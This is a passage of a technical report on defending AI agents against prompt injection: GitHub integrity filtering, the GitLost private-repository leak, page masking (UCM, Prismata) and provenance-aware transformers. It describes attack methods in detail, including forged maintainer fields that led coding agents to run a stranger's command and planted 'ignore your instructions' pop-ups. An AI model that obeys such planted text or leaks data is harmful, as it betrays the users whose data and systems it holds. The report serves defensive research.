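Each level can be written as a set containing its own tag and the tags of the levels below it. A past contributor's issue has {unapproved}, a maintainer's comment has {unapproved, approved}, and a merged commit has {unapproved, approved, merged}. An agent whose minimum is "approved" requires {unapproved, approved}. It may read the comment and the commit, which have both tags, but not the issue, which lacks the "approved" tag.

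The same agent can't write directly to the main branch, because data there carries the tag "merged", which the agent lacks. It can propose a change for a maintainer to review and merge. Merging deliberately raises the change's integrity, which is called endorsement in the DIFC literature. Approval labels are endorsements too.

The integrity half of these rules comes from Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, who published it in 1977. Earlier military models protected secrecy by stopping people from reading documents above their clearance. Biba reversed the rule to keep bad data out of trusted work. His strict policy forbids a program to read anything less trusted than itself or to write to anything more trusted. Integrity filtering applies the reading restriction to agents. Biba also described a looser policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the trust level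 of the least trusted thing it has read.

The rule on writing matters because agents leave things for one another. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes cache poisoning, in which an agent with low integrity saves data in a shared store and a run with higher integrity later loads it without checking where it came from. Meged's attack on the Codex workflow followed the same pattern, with a folder as the store. (The specification calls this a violation of Bell–LaPadula, but that model is about secrecy. Biba's is the one that forbids it.)

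### Separating labelling from enforcement

Two components apply the rules. The first, called a guard, assigns the labels. GitHub's guard uses the agent's request and the metadata GitHub returned to identify collaborators and check whether the project has merged a commit. The second, the reference monitor, compares the agent's labels with the data's. It treats a tag such as "approved:myorg/web-app" as a string of characters with no meaning.

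GitHub Next separates the guard from the monitor mainly because workflows will connect to other services. Jira, a program for tracking tasks, has its own user roles, so it needs its own guard, but the monitor can stay the same. A small monitor that only compares sets is also easier to check for mistakes than one that includes the details of every service.

Neither component has to interpret what a stranger wrote. An attacker can word an issue so that it persuades a model or confuses a detector, but the wording won't make the attacker a collaborator. This is the main advantage over the detectors, whose results varied widely with the type of text.

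The split doesn't protect against wrong labels. If a guard marks a stranger's comment as "approved", the monitor will pass it on every time.

### GitLost

GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them, so integrity filtering can't prevent leaks from one repository to another. Noma, the company that found ForcedLeak, demonstrated such a leak in July 2026 and named it GitLost. In *GitLost*, Levi, Noma's research lead, describes a workflow that ran whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

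Noma's issue looked like a note from a vice president of sales after a meeting. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the text, which contains three requests. The first two were for a new colour on the login page and the contents of the public repository's README. The third, beginning with "Additionally", was for the README from a private repository. The agent answered in a public comment that included the private README, which was only a couple of lines long.

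Levi writes that he repeatedly tested different wordings and that GitHub's guardrails failed when he added the word "Additionally". Press coverage presented this as a one-word bypass. Knowing whether the word mattered would require comparing how often the attack worked with and without it, since a model that usually refuses may comply on a later attempt anyway.

It is also unclear how an outsider's issue would have started the workflow. Levi says a GitHub automation assigned the issue, but according to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned it themselves. Outsiders can't normally assign issues, so a real attacker would need a project that assigns new issues automatically or a maintainer who assigns them by hand. Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers.

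Did integrity filtering fail here? mcp.directory includes it among the defences that were active, and the compiled workflow did have a setting for the minimum level. But the file contains only the name of a variable, whose value the system filled in when the workflow ran. Several explanations would fit what happened:

- The minimum may have been "none", which lets through everything except blocked users.
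- The issue may have come from an account that the filter correctly rated as "approved", such as the repository owner's.
- The workflow may have put the issue's text directly into the agent's prompt. The filter checks what GitHub's tools return, so it wouldn't have examined text that arrived this way.

GitLost is therefore not good evidence that integrity filtering fails. The filter should have removed the issue's text if a real outsider had written it, the default minimum had been in force, and the agent had fetched it through GitHub's tools. Assigning an issue isn't one of the endorsements that raise an item's level.

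The agent could read the private repository because the researchers had given it a token with broader access than the workflow's declared permissions. Several developers objected on the issue page that this was the researchers' mistake and not a vulnerability in GitHub. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames both an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. mcp.directory replies to the developers that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it demonstrates, and that what matters is how many organisations use a similar token. Nobody seems to have counted them. In September, Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reported no known attacks of this kind outside the demonstration.

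The secrecy rule would have stopped the leak no matter who wrote the issue. After reading the private README, the agent would have carried that repository's secrecy tag. The public issue has no such tag, so the monitor would have blocked the agent's comment.

The workflow did check the form of its output. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that an agent can't post anything itself. It proposes a comment, and a later stage checks whether the workflow allows comments, whether there are too many, and whether the text contains unwanted patterns such as secrets or links. The agent had permission to comment, and a short README contains nothing that looks like a password.

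Noma's advice, as reported in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), includes giving agents only the access they need and limiting what they can publish in response to an issue. A developer can already restrict access by listing the permitted repositories next to the minimum integrity level. If the list had contained only the public repository, the agent couldn't have fetched the private file through GitHub's tools.

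### When the trusted person isn't the attacker's obstacle

A trust anchor is a party or record assumed to be honest in a security argument. In integrity filtering, the project's maintainers are the trust anchor. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter will rate a comment "approved" if an attacker posts it from a stolen maintainer account.

Account theft on GitHub is common enough to take seriously. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen tokens to plant workflows that print a repository's secrets to a log. The security company Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts.

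The attackers in that campaign did not need to fool an agent. A thief who can push code can often steal secrets directly, so a gap in the filter may add little to the damage. The gap could still matter in public repositories. Since July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs there until a collaborator approves them, but a comment addressed to an agent that is already running needs no such approval. A thief could also use the stolen account to put an approval label on strangers' issues, or a refusal label on a genuine security report so that the agent never reads it.

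The more people an anchor includes, the weaker it is. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year. A project with 5 maintainers then has about a 5% chance of losing at least one account. If "approved" covers all 500 members of an organisation, the chance is over 99%. Setting the minimum to "merged" reduces this risk, because a comment from a stolen account won't reach the agent. The thief would instead have to get a change into the main branch.

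An attacker may not need to steal a trusted account if that account will repeat their words. The author association shows who posted a text, but that person may not have written it. For example, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's packages, is a trusted bot. Its pull requests usually quote the new version's release notes, which the package's author wrote. Under the documented rules, those notes would have the level "approved" although a stranger wrote them. The same applies to a customer's email that an employee copies into a private repository, since everything there counts as "approved". ForcedLeak relied on the same kind of unmarked outside text.

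The "merged" label has a similar weakness, because it applies no matter who wrote the commit. It means that someone with the right permission accepted the change, but a reviewer can miss an instruction planted in the documentation, as the participants in Kao and colleagues' study did.

### Edits after approval

GitHub users can edit their own issues, so an attacker could submit a harmless bug report, wait for a maintainer to add the approval label, and then replace the text. Neither GitHub's documentation of the filter nor GitHub Next's account says whether an edit cancels an approval. The label applies to the whole issue, so unless something else checks for edits, the new text keeps the level given to the old text.

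A commit can't be edited after a maintainer merges it. Git, the system that stores commits, identifies each one by a hash, a short string computed from its contents. Changing the contents changes the hash and creates a different commit, which the maintainer hasn't merged. A merged pull request is less secure than its commits, because its author can usually edit the description after the merge, and the pull request still counts as "merged" on GitHub.

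An issue tracker could protect approvals in the same way:

1. When a maintainer approves an item, the program stores a hash of the exact text.
2. When an agent requests the item, the program computes the hash again.
3. If the two differ, the item returns to its starting level until a maintainer approves the new version.

The maintainer would have to reapprove an issue after every corrected typo, which is a minor nuisance. The program should also compute the hash from the source text instead of the displayed page, because GitHub hides some of the text and a maintainer can't approve text they can't see. Ideally, the program would show the maintainer any hidden text before they approve the issue.

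### Sorting reports from newcomers

Filtering by author works well when an agent's task is internal to the project. An agent that tidies up code has little need for strangers' comments, and GitHub Next recommends "merged" for it. Filtering is harder for triage, which means sorting and labelling new issues, because the people with something new to report are often strangers.

GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level for triage, which lets in past contributors and excludes accounts that have no history with the project. This shuts out many honest users, because a user who finds and reports a bug usually has no such history. It also only slows down a patient attacker, who can become a past contributor by getting one small correction accepted.

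The same article's example of a daily triage workflow sets the minimum to "approved" and includes an instruction to label new issues "from trusted contributors". The setting is safe, but the agent no longer does most of the triage a public project would want.

Filtering can also make an agent's answers misleading. The gateway gives the agent a shorter list and records the removals in a log. If a maintainer asks whether anyone has reported data loss, and every such report came from a newcomer, the agent may answer that nobody has. Lockdown's error message for a single issue is clumsier, but it shows that something is missing. An agent program could avoid the problem by telling the model how many items it withheld, without passing on any of their text.

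Approval labels let a newcomer's report reach the agent, but a maintainer has to read it first. If a project receives 200 issues from newcomers a month and each takes two minutes to check, the maintainer spends nearly seven hours a month on work that the agent was supposed to do. The maintainer may also start approving issues at a glance, as people do with permission requests.

Vouch, a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, reduces this work by having people approve authors instead of individual items. Willison (2026) reports in *7th February 2026* that a project's contributors vouch for people they trust and denounce bad actors, and that people no one has vouched for can't contribute. Hashimoto built it to limit the flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests, not to protect agents. Vouching for someone once covers everything they write later. This saves time, but an attacker only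 has to behave well until someone vouches for them.

For public triage, it seems more practical to let the agent read everything and restrict what it can do. GitHub takes this approach for spam detection, where it recommends a minimum of "none" and warns against applying the workflow's outputs without review. If an agent can only choose one of ten labels, has no secrets, and no other agent reads its files, the worst a hostile issue can cause is a wrong label.

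### Reputation, votes and accepted answers

Stack Overflow also shows who wrote each answer and what other people thought of it. An agent might be able to use that information the way GitHub uses author associations and approval labels. The entries below are judgements based on how such sites work, not on measured attacks.

| Signal | Who grants it | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation, a score that members earn mostly from votes on their posts | Many voters, over months or years | Write useful answers for a while, or buy or steal an old account |
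| Votes on the answer | Any member with voting rights | Vote from several accounts, or post a good answer and edit it later |
| Accepted answer | The person who asked the question | Ask the question from a second account |

Accepted-answer status is the easiest signal to fake, since an attacker can both ask the question and answer it in an afternoon. Votes take more effort to fake, and Stack Overflow looks for coordinated voting and reverses it. A high reputation takes the most effort to build from nothing, but an attacker who steals an established account gets its reputation immediately.

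All three signals can remain in place after an edit, as GitHub's labels may. An answer that received 300 votes in 2019 keeps its score if its author adds a line today. Members with enough reputation can also edit other people's answers, so the person named below an answer may not have written a dangerous line in it. But the edit history is public, so an agent program could ignore votes on any recently edited answer.

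Even honest votes are a weak sign of safety. People vote for an answer because it solved their problem, and a hostile answer can do that while also including a harmful line. Someone may notice the line and leave a warning, but this is more likely on a popular answer than on one about a rare error. Voters also see only what their browser displays, so they can't object to text that only an agent receives.

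Stack Overflow's reputation signals differ from GitHub's mainly in who grants them. A GitHub project's maintainers choose their collaborators and suffer if they choose badly, whereas Stack Overflow's voters have no connection to the person whose agent reads the answer and lose nothing if that agent leaks a password. Reputation therefore can't serve as a trust anchor, though it may still help estimate the chance of an attack, since throwaway accounts won't have much of it.

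A company could create its own anchor by having its developers approve particular versions of answers and storing a hash of each. Its agents could then treat those versions like approved issues. But the list would cover only problems someone at the company had already looked up, and an agent is most likely to search for an error nobody there has seen.

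## Trust by part of the page

GitHub's filters depend on a record of who wrote each item. An online shop usually gives an agent only a page that mixes the owner's menus and buttons with customer reviews, other sellers' listings and advertisements. If the agent program could tell these regions apart, it could distrust the reviews without distrusting the checkout button.

Telling the regions of a page apart requires reading the page, and a stranger may have written part of it. The name of a tool such as `send_email` shows what the tool does before the agent reads any mail, but a browser agent's actions are more like "click element 101". *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a click might complete a purchase, answer a review or open an advert, and that only the surrounding page shows which.

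### The page as a tree

When a browser loads a page, it builds a Document Object Model (DOM), a tree in which each element, such as a heading or a button, sits inside a larger one. A much simplified shop page might look like this:

```
page
├── header
│   └── account menu
│       └── button "Reset password"
└── main
    ├── product "Silk bow tie"
    │   └── button "Add to cart"
    └── section "Customer reviews"
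        └── review by Eve
            └── button "Reply"
```

The shop's developers write this structure once, and the server fills it with whatever customers post. Developers also give elements class names, mostly so they can style all elements of one kind together. If every review has the class `review-text`, a short pattern called a CSS selector can pick out all of them, including any posted later. A program can therefore often locate strangers' text without reading it.

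### Hiding what the owner can't vouch for

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues use this structure in Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), the system they describe in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. They count text as untrusted if the page's owner can't vouch for it. This includes reviews and comments, and also material that the owner collected from elsewhere, such as other companies' listings. UCM works as follows:

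1. The program finds every element with a label marking it as untrusted and covers it with a numbered placeholder, such as "review:3".
2. The agent's model receives a screenshot of the masked page. It can read the owner's text and may click a placeholder, for example to open a post, but the click doesn't reveal the hidden text.
3. If the task depends on hidden text, the agent sends a question about one placeholder to a quarantined model, a separate model that reads untrusted text and may return only restricted answers. The agent chooses the type of answer in advance: yes or no, a number within a stated range, a date, or one of up to ten listed options.
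4. The quarantined model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The program discards the reasoning, checks that the answer has the right type and passes it on.

A hostile review can make the quarantined model give a false answer. But if the agent asked for a number from 1 to 5, the review can't make the answer "log in again at this address". The instruction never reaches the model that acts, so this protection, unlike a detector's, doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker words the instruction.

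Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a forum, a shop and a job board, to test whether agents can still work with masking. Each site had five tasks that needed hidden text and five that didn't. Agents running on three models succeeded about as often with masking as without it, in both groups of tasks. Depending on the model and the group, the typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with masking. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the page had less to distract the agent.

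The researchers labelled every element of these sites themselves, so the tests show how well masking works when the labels are perfect. They also hand-labelled a working copy of GitLab and tested agents on 41 kinds of task there. The agents declared four kinds unsolvable, all of which needed free text such as a contributor's name or the contents of a file.

None of the twelve strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against UCM. Without a defence, the same agent had an attack success rate of 17%, which fell to 8% when its instructions included a written warning. Most of the attacks were disguised as a signed note from the user. Another model had rewritten the text of three of them after analysing why earlier attempts failed. This was a small test on one agent, and the argument about answer types is stronger evidence for UCM.

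That argument applies to planted instructions but not to false answers. Suppose the user asks the agent to add "stefan01" to a project as a developer. The agent types "stefan" into the search box, sees a list of masked names and asks the quarantined model whether each one is stefan01. Nikolić and colleagues describe an attacker who registers the name "stefan_i_am_the_right_person". If that name leads the quarantined model to answer yes, the attacker gets access to the project.

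This attack is much harder than planting a comment because the attacker would have to guess the task and the search term. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering.

### Who writes the labels

UCM's guarantee holds only if every element is labeled correctly. The researchers would prefer site owners to supply the labels, because owners know which parts of their pages show other people's text. By their count, 15 to 30 selectors per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

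*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), which also masks untrusted regions, needed more rules for some sites. It used 18 for a discussion forum, 24 for an online shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages, where customers' names, addresses and search terms appear almost everywhere. The paper lists its reliance on hand-written rules as a limitation. Each rule pairs a selector with a trust label, so the two GitLab counts are roughly comparable, and one team wrote at least twice as many as the other.

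UCM and Secure-CUA also differ on what to hide. UCM treats a shop's official product descriptions as trusted, while the rules for Secure-CUA hide product names, descriptions and specifications along with the reviews. Both choices are reasonable, because some shops write their own descriptions and others copy them from suppliers. Whoever writes rules for a shop has to know which it does, and the page's structure may not show it.

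Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a model could write the rules instead. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each page's DOM with the text removed, so that no planted instruction could influence the labelling. They also gave it a short description of the site, which said, for instance, that outside sellers write the listings on Booking.com. The table compares the model's selectors with the researchers' own. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the element types that either the model or the researchers marked as untrusted.

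| Site | Both marked it | Only the model did | Only the researchers did | Untrusted types the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | about 1 in 15 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | none |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | about 1 in 10 |

These results are good for a system that only has to reduce risk, but not for one that offers a guarantee. If the missed type on GitLab were the issue description, the agent would see every stranger's bug report.

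The researchers tested almost exactly this mistake by marking the issue description as trusted in the strengthened WASP attacks. The attacks' success rate rose from 0% to 6%, still below the 17% without any defence. The researchers suggest that the agent was more cautious because its instructions warned about hidden content. But there were only twelve attacks, so 17% is about two successes and 6% is fewer than one. That is too few to show how much protection remains after a labelling mistake.

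The risk from a forgotten rule depends on the default. UCM shows the agent everything that no rule marks as untrusted, so a forgotten rule can expose the agent to an attack. Within the content an application displays, the system by Seip and colleagues hides every element that no rule marks as trusted, so a forgotten rule usually just hides some useful text from the agent. A wrong rule can still reveal a stranger's text, which they say breaks the system's guarantee.

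*SPIDES* (2026) describes a browser agent that uses both defaults. The user keeps a list of sites whose owners they trust to label their pages. On those sites, the agent program treats unlabeled content as trusted. On all other sites, it ignores the owner's labels and treats the whole page as untrusted.

Owners have little reason to write such labels until agents use them. But Chrome for Developers (2026) already advises sites that offer tools to agents through WebMCP to add a similar marker, `untrustedContentHint`, to any tool that returns user-generated content. The marker applies to a tool's output rather than a region of a page, but the owner has to make the same judgement about which content comes from users.

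### Prismata's labels for a particular task

Prismata needs no labels from the site's owner. It reads the page as text and decides, for each task, what the agent may see and which controls it may use. It sorts content by four origins: the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external sources such as advertisers. Each time the agent is about to look at a page, Prismata does the following:

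1. A model that sees only the user's task decides which of the four origins the task requires.
2. For every link, button and form field, a model sees the task and the path from the root of the DOM to that control. It decides whether the task needs the control.
3. Another check works down the tree from the root. It labels each element using only that element and the ones above it, with everything below still hidden. When a heading such as "Customer reviews" or a class such as `review-card` shows that strangers' text is coming, the label applies to everything underneath and the check stops there.
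4. Ordinary code applies the stricter of the two decisions. It removes content the task doesn't need, makes some of the rest read-only, and rejects any action on a control that the agent may not use.

An element can never have a more trusted label than the element that contains it, which is Biba's rule applied to a page. No part of a review can be labeled as the developers' own content, even if the reviewer writes that it is.

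The paths limit what an attacker can influence. In the simplified shop page, the path to "Reset password" runs through the header and the account menu. Eve's review is elsewhere in the tree, so the model that judges the button never receives it. To mislead that model, Eve would have to get her text onto the path, with no heading or class name above it that identifies it as user-generated.

Villa and colleagues measured how often real pages would allow this. They collected 5,664 pages from more than 1,500 sites, half from Common Crawl and half from recorded browsing tasks, and had language models mark the text that didn't come from the developers. Of these 90,408 items, 1,086 (1.2%) were on the path to something an agent could click or fill in. Something higher on the path signalled the change of author in all but 94 of those cases, or about 0.1% of all the items.

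They lower this figure to 0.017% by setting aside 79 cases in which the control was an ordinary link. Following an internal link on a well-built site shouldn't change anything, and they don't count links to other sites among the attacks they defend against. But the attacks in their main tests try to get the agent to click through to a malicious site, so 0.1% seems the safer figure. That 0.1% is a share of items, not pages. If each of the 94 cases was on a different page, about 1 page in 60 had one, and an attacker can look for those pages.

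### How Prismata performed

The main tests used three kinds of pop-up made to look like advertisements. One offered a shortcut, another claimed the task was already complete, and the third told the agent to ignore its instructions. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini.

| Result | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Attack success, false completion | 92.5% | 0% |
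| Attack success, "ignore your instructions" | 100% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| User's task completed during an attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| User's task completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

In the last row, the agent lost about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do. A better agent might lose a larger share, because an agent that completes only 30% of its tasks seldom gets far enough for a restriction to matter. In a matched set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused earlier decisions about similar pages.

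Pop-ups are a favourable case for Prismata because few tasks need them and it can remove them. Villa and colleagues also ran WASP attacks, but only 1 of 21 succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with it, so that comparison shows little about how well the defence works.

Villa and colleagues checked the labels separately by having a security expert label 20 pages by hand, which took about an hour per page. The expert would have allowed 98.7% of the elements that the most precise model left available to the agent, and blocked the other 1.3%, or about 1 in 77. Many pages have more than 77 elements, and they concede that one wrong label on an important element could let an attack through.

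### One hostile review in both systems

Villa and colleagues illustrate their design with a shopper, Alice, and an attacker, Eve, who posts a review on the page for a bow tie. The damage the review can do depends on whether Alice's task requires reading reviews. In the table, the requests for a password reset and for card details come from their paper. This report adds the other two, which follow from how the systems work.

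| Alice's task | What Eve's review tries to do | UCM | Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a new bow tie | Get the agent to reset Alice's password | The agent sees a placeholder and has no reason to ask about it | Removes the review and disables the password button |
| Order the best-reviewed bow tie | Get the agent to post Alice's card details in a reply | The agent learns only a rating | The agent reads the review but can't use the reply button |
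| Order the best-reviewed bow tie | Get the agent to change the delivery address | The agent learns only a rating | The agent may obey, because ordering requires the address field |
| Order the best-reviewed bow tie | Praise a bad bow tie | Eve can corrupt one rating | The agent may believe the praise |

When the task needs reviews, Prismata shows them to the agent as read-only text. The agent can't click anything in a review but can still be persuaded by it. Choudhary and colleagues object that an attacker can then steer the agent toward any control the task permits. Villa and colleagues say that they defend only against attacks that need more permissions than the task does, and they leave fake reviews to the shop's moderators.

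UCM somewhat limits the effect of fake reviews, because the quarantined model reads each review in a separate query. Eve's text can affect the answer about her own review but not the answers about other people's. If 20 honest reviews average 4.0 stars and Eve's counts as a 5, the average rises to about 4.05. With only two honest reviews averaging 3.0, it rises to about 3.7.

Restricted answers can still mislead an agent that asks the wrong question. If it asks whether any review mentions a recall, the kettle review that falsely reported one would produce a "yes", and the agent might well order the more expensive model on its own initiative. Choudhary and colleagues make the general criticism that UCM restricts the form of an answer but not what the agent then does with it.

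Eve could also put her instruction in a photograph. UCM masks both images and text in untrusted regions, so an agent working from the masked screenshot never sees the photograph. Prismata filters only text. It protects an agent that reads pages as text, but an agent that also looked at an unfiltered screenshot would see the photograph.

### When the owner isn't honest

Both systems assume that the site's owner doesn't attack visitors. Nikolić and colleagues argue that every security guarantee needs a trust anchor and that this assumption is modest. They say that a malicious site can harm a visitor just by loading, and that about half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations that would suffer if they attacked their users. They suggest using UCM on a list of trusted domains and weaker defences on other sites.

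A list of trusted domains is more defensible here than as a network rule, because putting github.com on it would mean only trusting GitHub not to plant attacks in its own menus and to label its users' text correctly. It wouldn't imply that the text in an issue is safe.

Still, site operators had planted most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in their crawl, and UCM would show an agent any of these that appeared in visible, owner-controlled parts of a page. Few of the instructions were meant to steal or destroy anything, so the assumption may hold well enough on large sites. It is weakest when an agent follows search results to sites that nobody has put on a list.

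An honest owner may also be unable to vouch for most of the site's content. The Secure-CUA rules for GitLab hide project names, issues, commit messages, file names, rendered documents and the contents of the code editor, so even the README of a project whose maintainers the user trusts is hidden. Only GitLab's own interface remains visible, which is enough to find a button but not to install a program. An agent program could reveal the maintainers' text by combining these rules with a record of who wrote each piece of text, but neither UCM nor Prismata does this.

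### A bug report that the agent has to understand

The ordinary request "Summarize this issue thread and fix the bug" is close to the worst case for any system that hides strangers' text. The agent needs to know what the reporter did, what happened and what should have happened instead, and sorting the thread into a few categories would not preserve those details.

How often tasks need free text is uncertain. Only four of UCM's 41 GitLab tasks did, but many of the others involved little more than finding a page or changing a setting. In tests of Secure-CUA, agents could request free text and did so in 47.6% of 66,175 queries. That probably overstates the need. In one example from the agents' instructions, the program requests an author's name and compares it with the target name, but a yes-or-no question would also have worked.

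The summary is the easier half of the request. A quarantined model could write it, and the program could show it to the user without the agent's model reading it. A hostile thread could still make the summary false, but it couldn't make the agent do anything. This protection ends if the user then asks the agent to do what the second commenter suggests, because the agent needs to know what the suggestion is.

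UCM's restricted answers carry too little information for the fix. The agent may ask five questions about each element. With ten options per question, there are 100,000 possible combinations of answers, which is enough to sort issues but not to pass on an error message and the steps that produced it. In UCM's tests, an agent that declared a task unsolvable could request a free-text answer, subject to the user's approval. The user saw the question, the hidden text and the proposed answer, and could edit the answer. This restored the success rate on GitLab, but the user has to read what they had asked the agent to read and notice anything hostile in it. None of the fifteen people who reviewed READMEs for Kao and colleagues noticed anything hostile.

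Prismata would let the agent read the thread, since the task requires it. It could still block controls unrelated to the bug, such as the one that deletes the project. But it couldn't stop a persuasive report from getting the agent to add a flaw to the code, because editing code is part of the task.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, the work from which UCM takes its restricted answers, designed a bug-fixing agent that passes on more than a label but less than free text:

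1. A quarantined agent reads the report and investigates the code. It returns a list of suspicious regions in the code and a bug category from a fixed list.
2. A planner that hasn't seen the report receives this list and a clean copy of the code. It writes several plausible plans for a fix.
3. A judge reads the report, the end of the quarantined agent's reasoning and its attempted fix. It may return only the number of the best plan.
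4. The agent that makes the actual change receives the list and the chosen plan in place of the report.

Suppose a customer reports that an invoice rounds half a cent down when it should round up. The planner uses the list of regions to find the rounding code and proposes a few rounding rules, and the judge picks the right one. The customer's wording never reaches the agent that edits the code.

An attacker could instead write a report that directs the planner to the login code and gets the judge to choose whichever plan weakens a check, so someone should still review the change. But the attacker can only choose among plans the planner wrote, so they can't get the user's passwords uploaded unless the planner proposes it unprompted.

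The same restriction excludes honest reports that contain unusual requests. If the customer needs invoices in a format that only their company uses, the planner won't generate a plan for that, so the judge can't score one.

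## Carrying provenance from the text to the action

When an agent has to read a stranger's bug report, a label showing who wrote it protects the user only if the model or the code around it uses the label. The agent program can state the source in the model's prompt, build it into the numbers the model computes with, or have ordinary code check it before carrying out an action. An attacker who knows how the defence works and can write anything in the untrusted text has very different options against each of these.

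### Naming the source in the prompt

The simplest method is to put markers around a stranger's text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested five prompt-based defences on LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024. In its main test, 32.5% of planted instructions worked with no defence, and between 10.9% and 30.9% worked with one, depending on the defence. On other tests, some defences made the attacks more successful. For example, enclosing the untrusted text in random characters raised the success rate on maths-tutoring questions from 17.2% to 26.6%.

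Newer models need less help from the prompt because they have already learned in training to ignore planted instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), only 0.2% of 935 fixed attacks succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence.

A label in the prompt is still only advice to the model, and an attacker can write text that looks like a label. If an attack fools the model, the attacker can do whatever the agent has permission to do.

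### Forged provenance

An agent that fetches a GitHub issue receives each comment with fields such as the author's name and role. GitHub fills in those fields, and the commenter writes only the body. But the model receives everything as one run of text, with punctuation marking where each field ends. In an agent data injection attack, the commenter writes a body that imitates the fields, so the text appears to contain a second comment written by a maintainer.

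Ordinary software wouldn't make this mistake because it follows exact rules about which punctuation counts, whereas a language model only estimates where a field ends. Choi and colleagues found that forgeries can work even when the punctuation is wrong. Across six models, mostly from the second half of 2025, forgeries succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33% to 100% of the time in descriptions of web pages. On GPT-5.2, web-page forgeries always worked with the exact punctuation and worked 20% to 53% of the time with inexact punctuation.

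The researchers also attacked real products. In one test, the user told a coding agent to apply only a fix that a maintainer had recommended. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran a stranger's command because they mistook the stranger for a maintainer. These agents ask for approval before running a command, but the explanation they displayed repeated the false attribution, so a careful user could easily have approved the command.

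Forged-data attacks worked in 49.1% of 108 attempts against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all planted instructions. The agent was still doing the user's task, so it had no suspicious instruction to refuse. A commercial-style injection detector flagged none of the 108 attacks.

Adding a random string to each genuine field name makes the fields harder to imitate. This reduced the attack's success rate to 28.7%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in a history the agent had to total. ChatGPT Atlas, which identifies page elements by random strings, resisted the browser version of the attack.

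GitHub's integrity filter isn't exposed to this forgery in the same way, because its gateway checks GitHub's record of the author before the model receives the text. A comment forged to look like a maintainer's keeps the integrity level of the stranger who posted it. The forgery is dangerous when a program passes the author field to the model and relies on the model to work out who wrote what.

### Building the source into the model

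Zhang, Huang and Gu propose Provenance-Aware Transformers, which give the model the source separately from the words. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.) The agent program assigns each token to one of four "rings":

- Ring 0 is for the developer's instructions.
- Ring 1 is for the model's own earlier output.
- Ring 2 is for the user's words and other permitted content.
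- Ring 3 is for untrusted outside text.

An attacker can write "this is Ring 0" in a comment, but the program will still put those words in Ring 3.

A model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The first addition to the model is a vector for each ring, which the model adds to the token's own:

input = token vector + α × ring vector

The second addition is α, a number the model learns in training. It keeps the ring's contribution from fading as the model rescales its vectors.

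The third addition changes attention, the mechanism by which the model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Normally, the attention score depends only on the tokens' content and position. The new score is

score = usual score + B(ring of the reading token, ring of the token it reads)

B is a table of 16 numbers, one for each ordered pair of rings. Before the final stage of training, 14 of them are zero. The other two are large negative numbers, which apply when the model's own output or the user's text attends to Ring 3. Attention weights are exponential in the score, so subtracting 5, for example, would shrink a token's weight to about 0.7% of its former size, relative to the others. The user's text needs the restriction too, because it might otherwise pick up information from Ring 3 and pass it on to the output.

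Zhang, Huang and Gu added these parts to existing models and trained them in two stages:

1. They used 105,000 conversations, exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks to teach the model to work with the new parts.
2. They used about 60,000 examples to teach it to ignore Ring 3. In 24,079 of them, they planted an instruction to output a particular string, so the string's appearance would show that the model had obeyed.

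The paper also tests a model fine-tuned without the new parts, to find out whether they mattered. The table shows how often attacks on LLaMA-3-8B worked. Only the first test resembles the training data.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, without rings | Provenance-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

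Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement on this model. The rings helped more on Mistral-7B, where they cut the success rate on PI-Attack from 17.8% to 0.03%. When the researchers set B to zero in the finished LLaMA model, attacks on SEP worked 72% of the time, more than twice as often as on the original. The finished model therefore relies almost entirely on those 16 numbers to resist attacks. Attackers who had full access to the model's weights and optimised their text against it succeeded less than 2% of the time.

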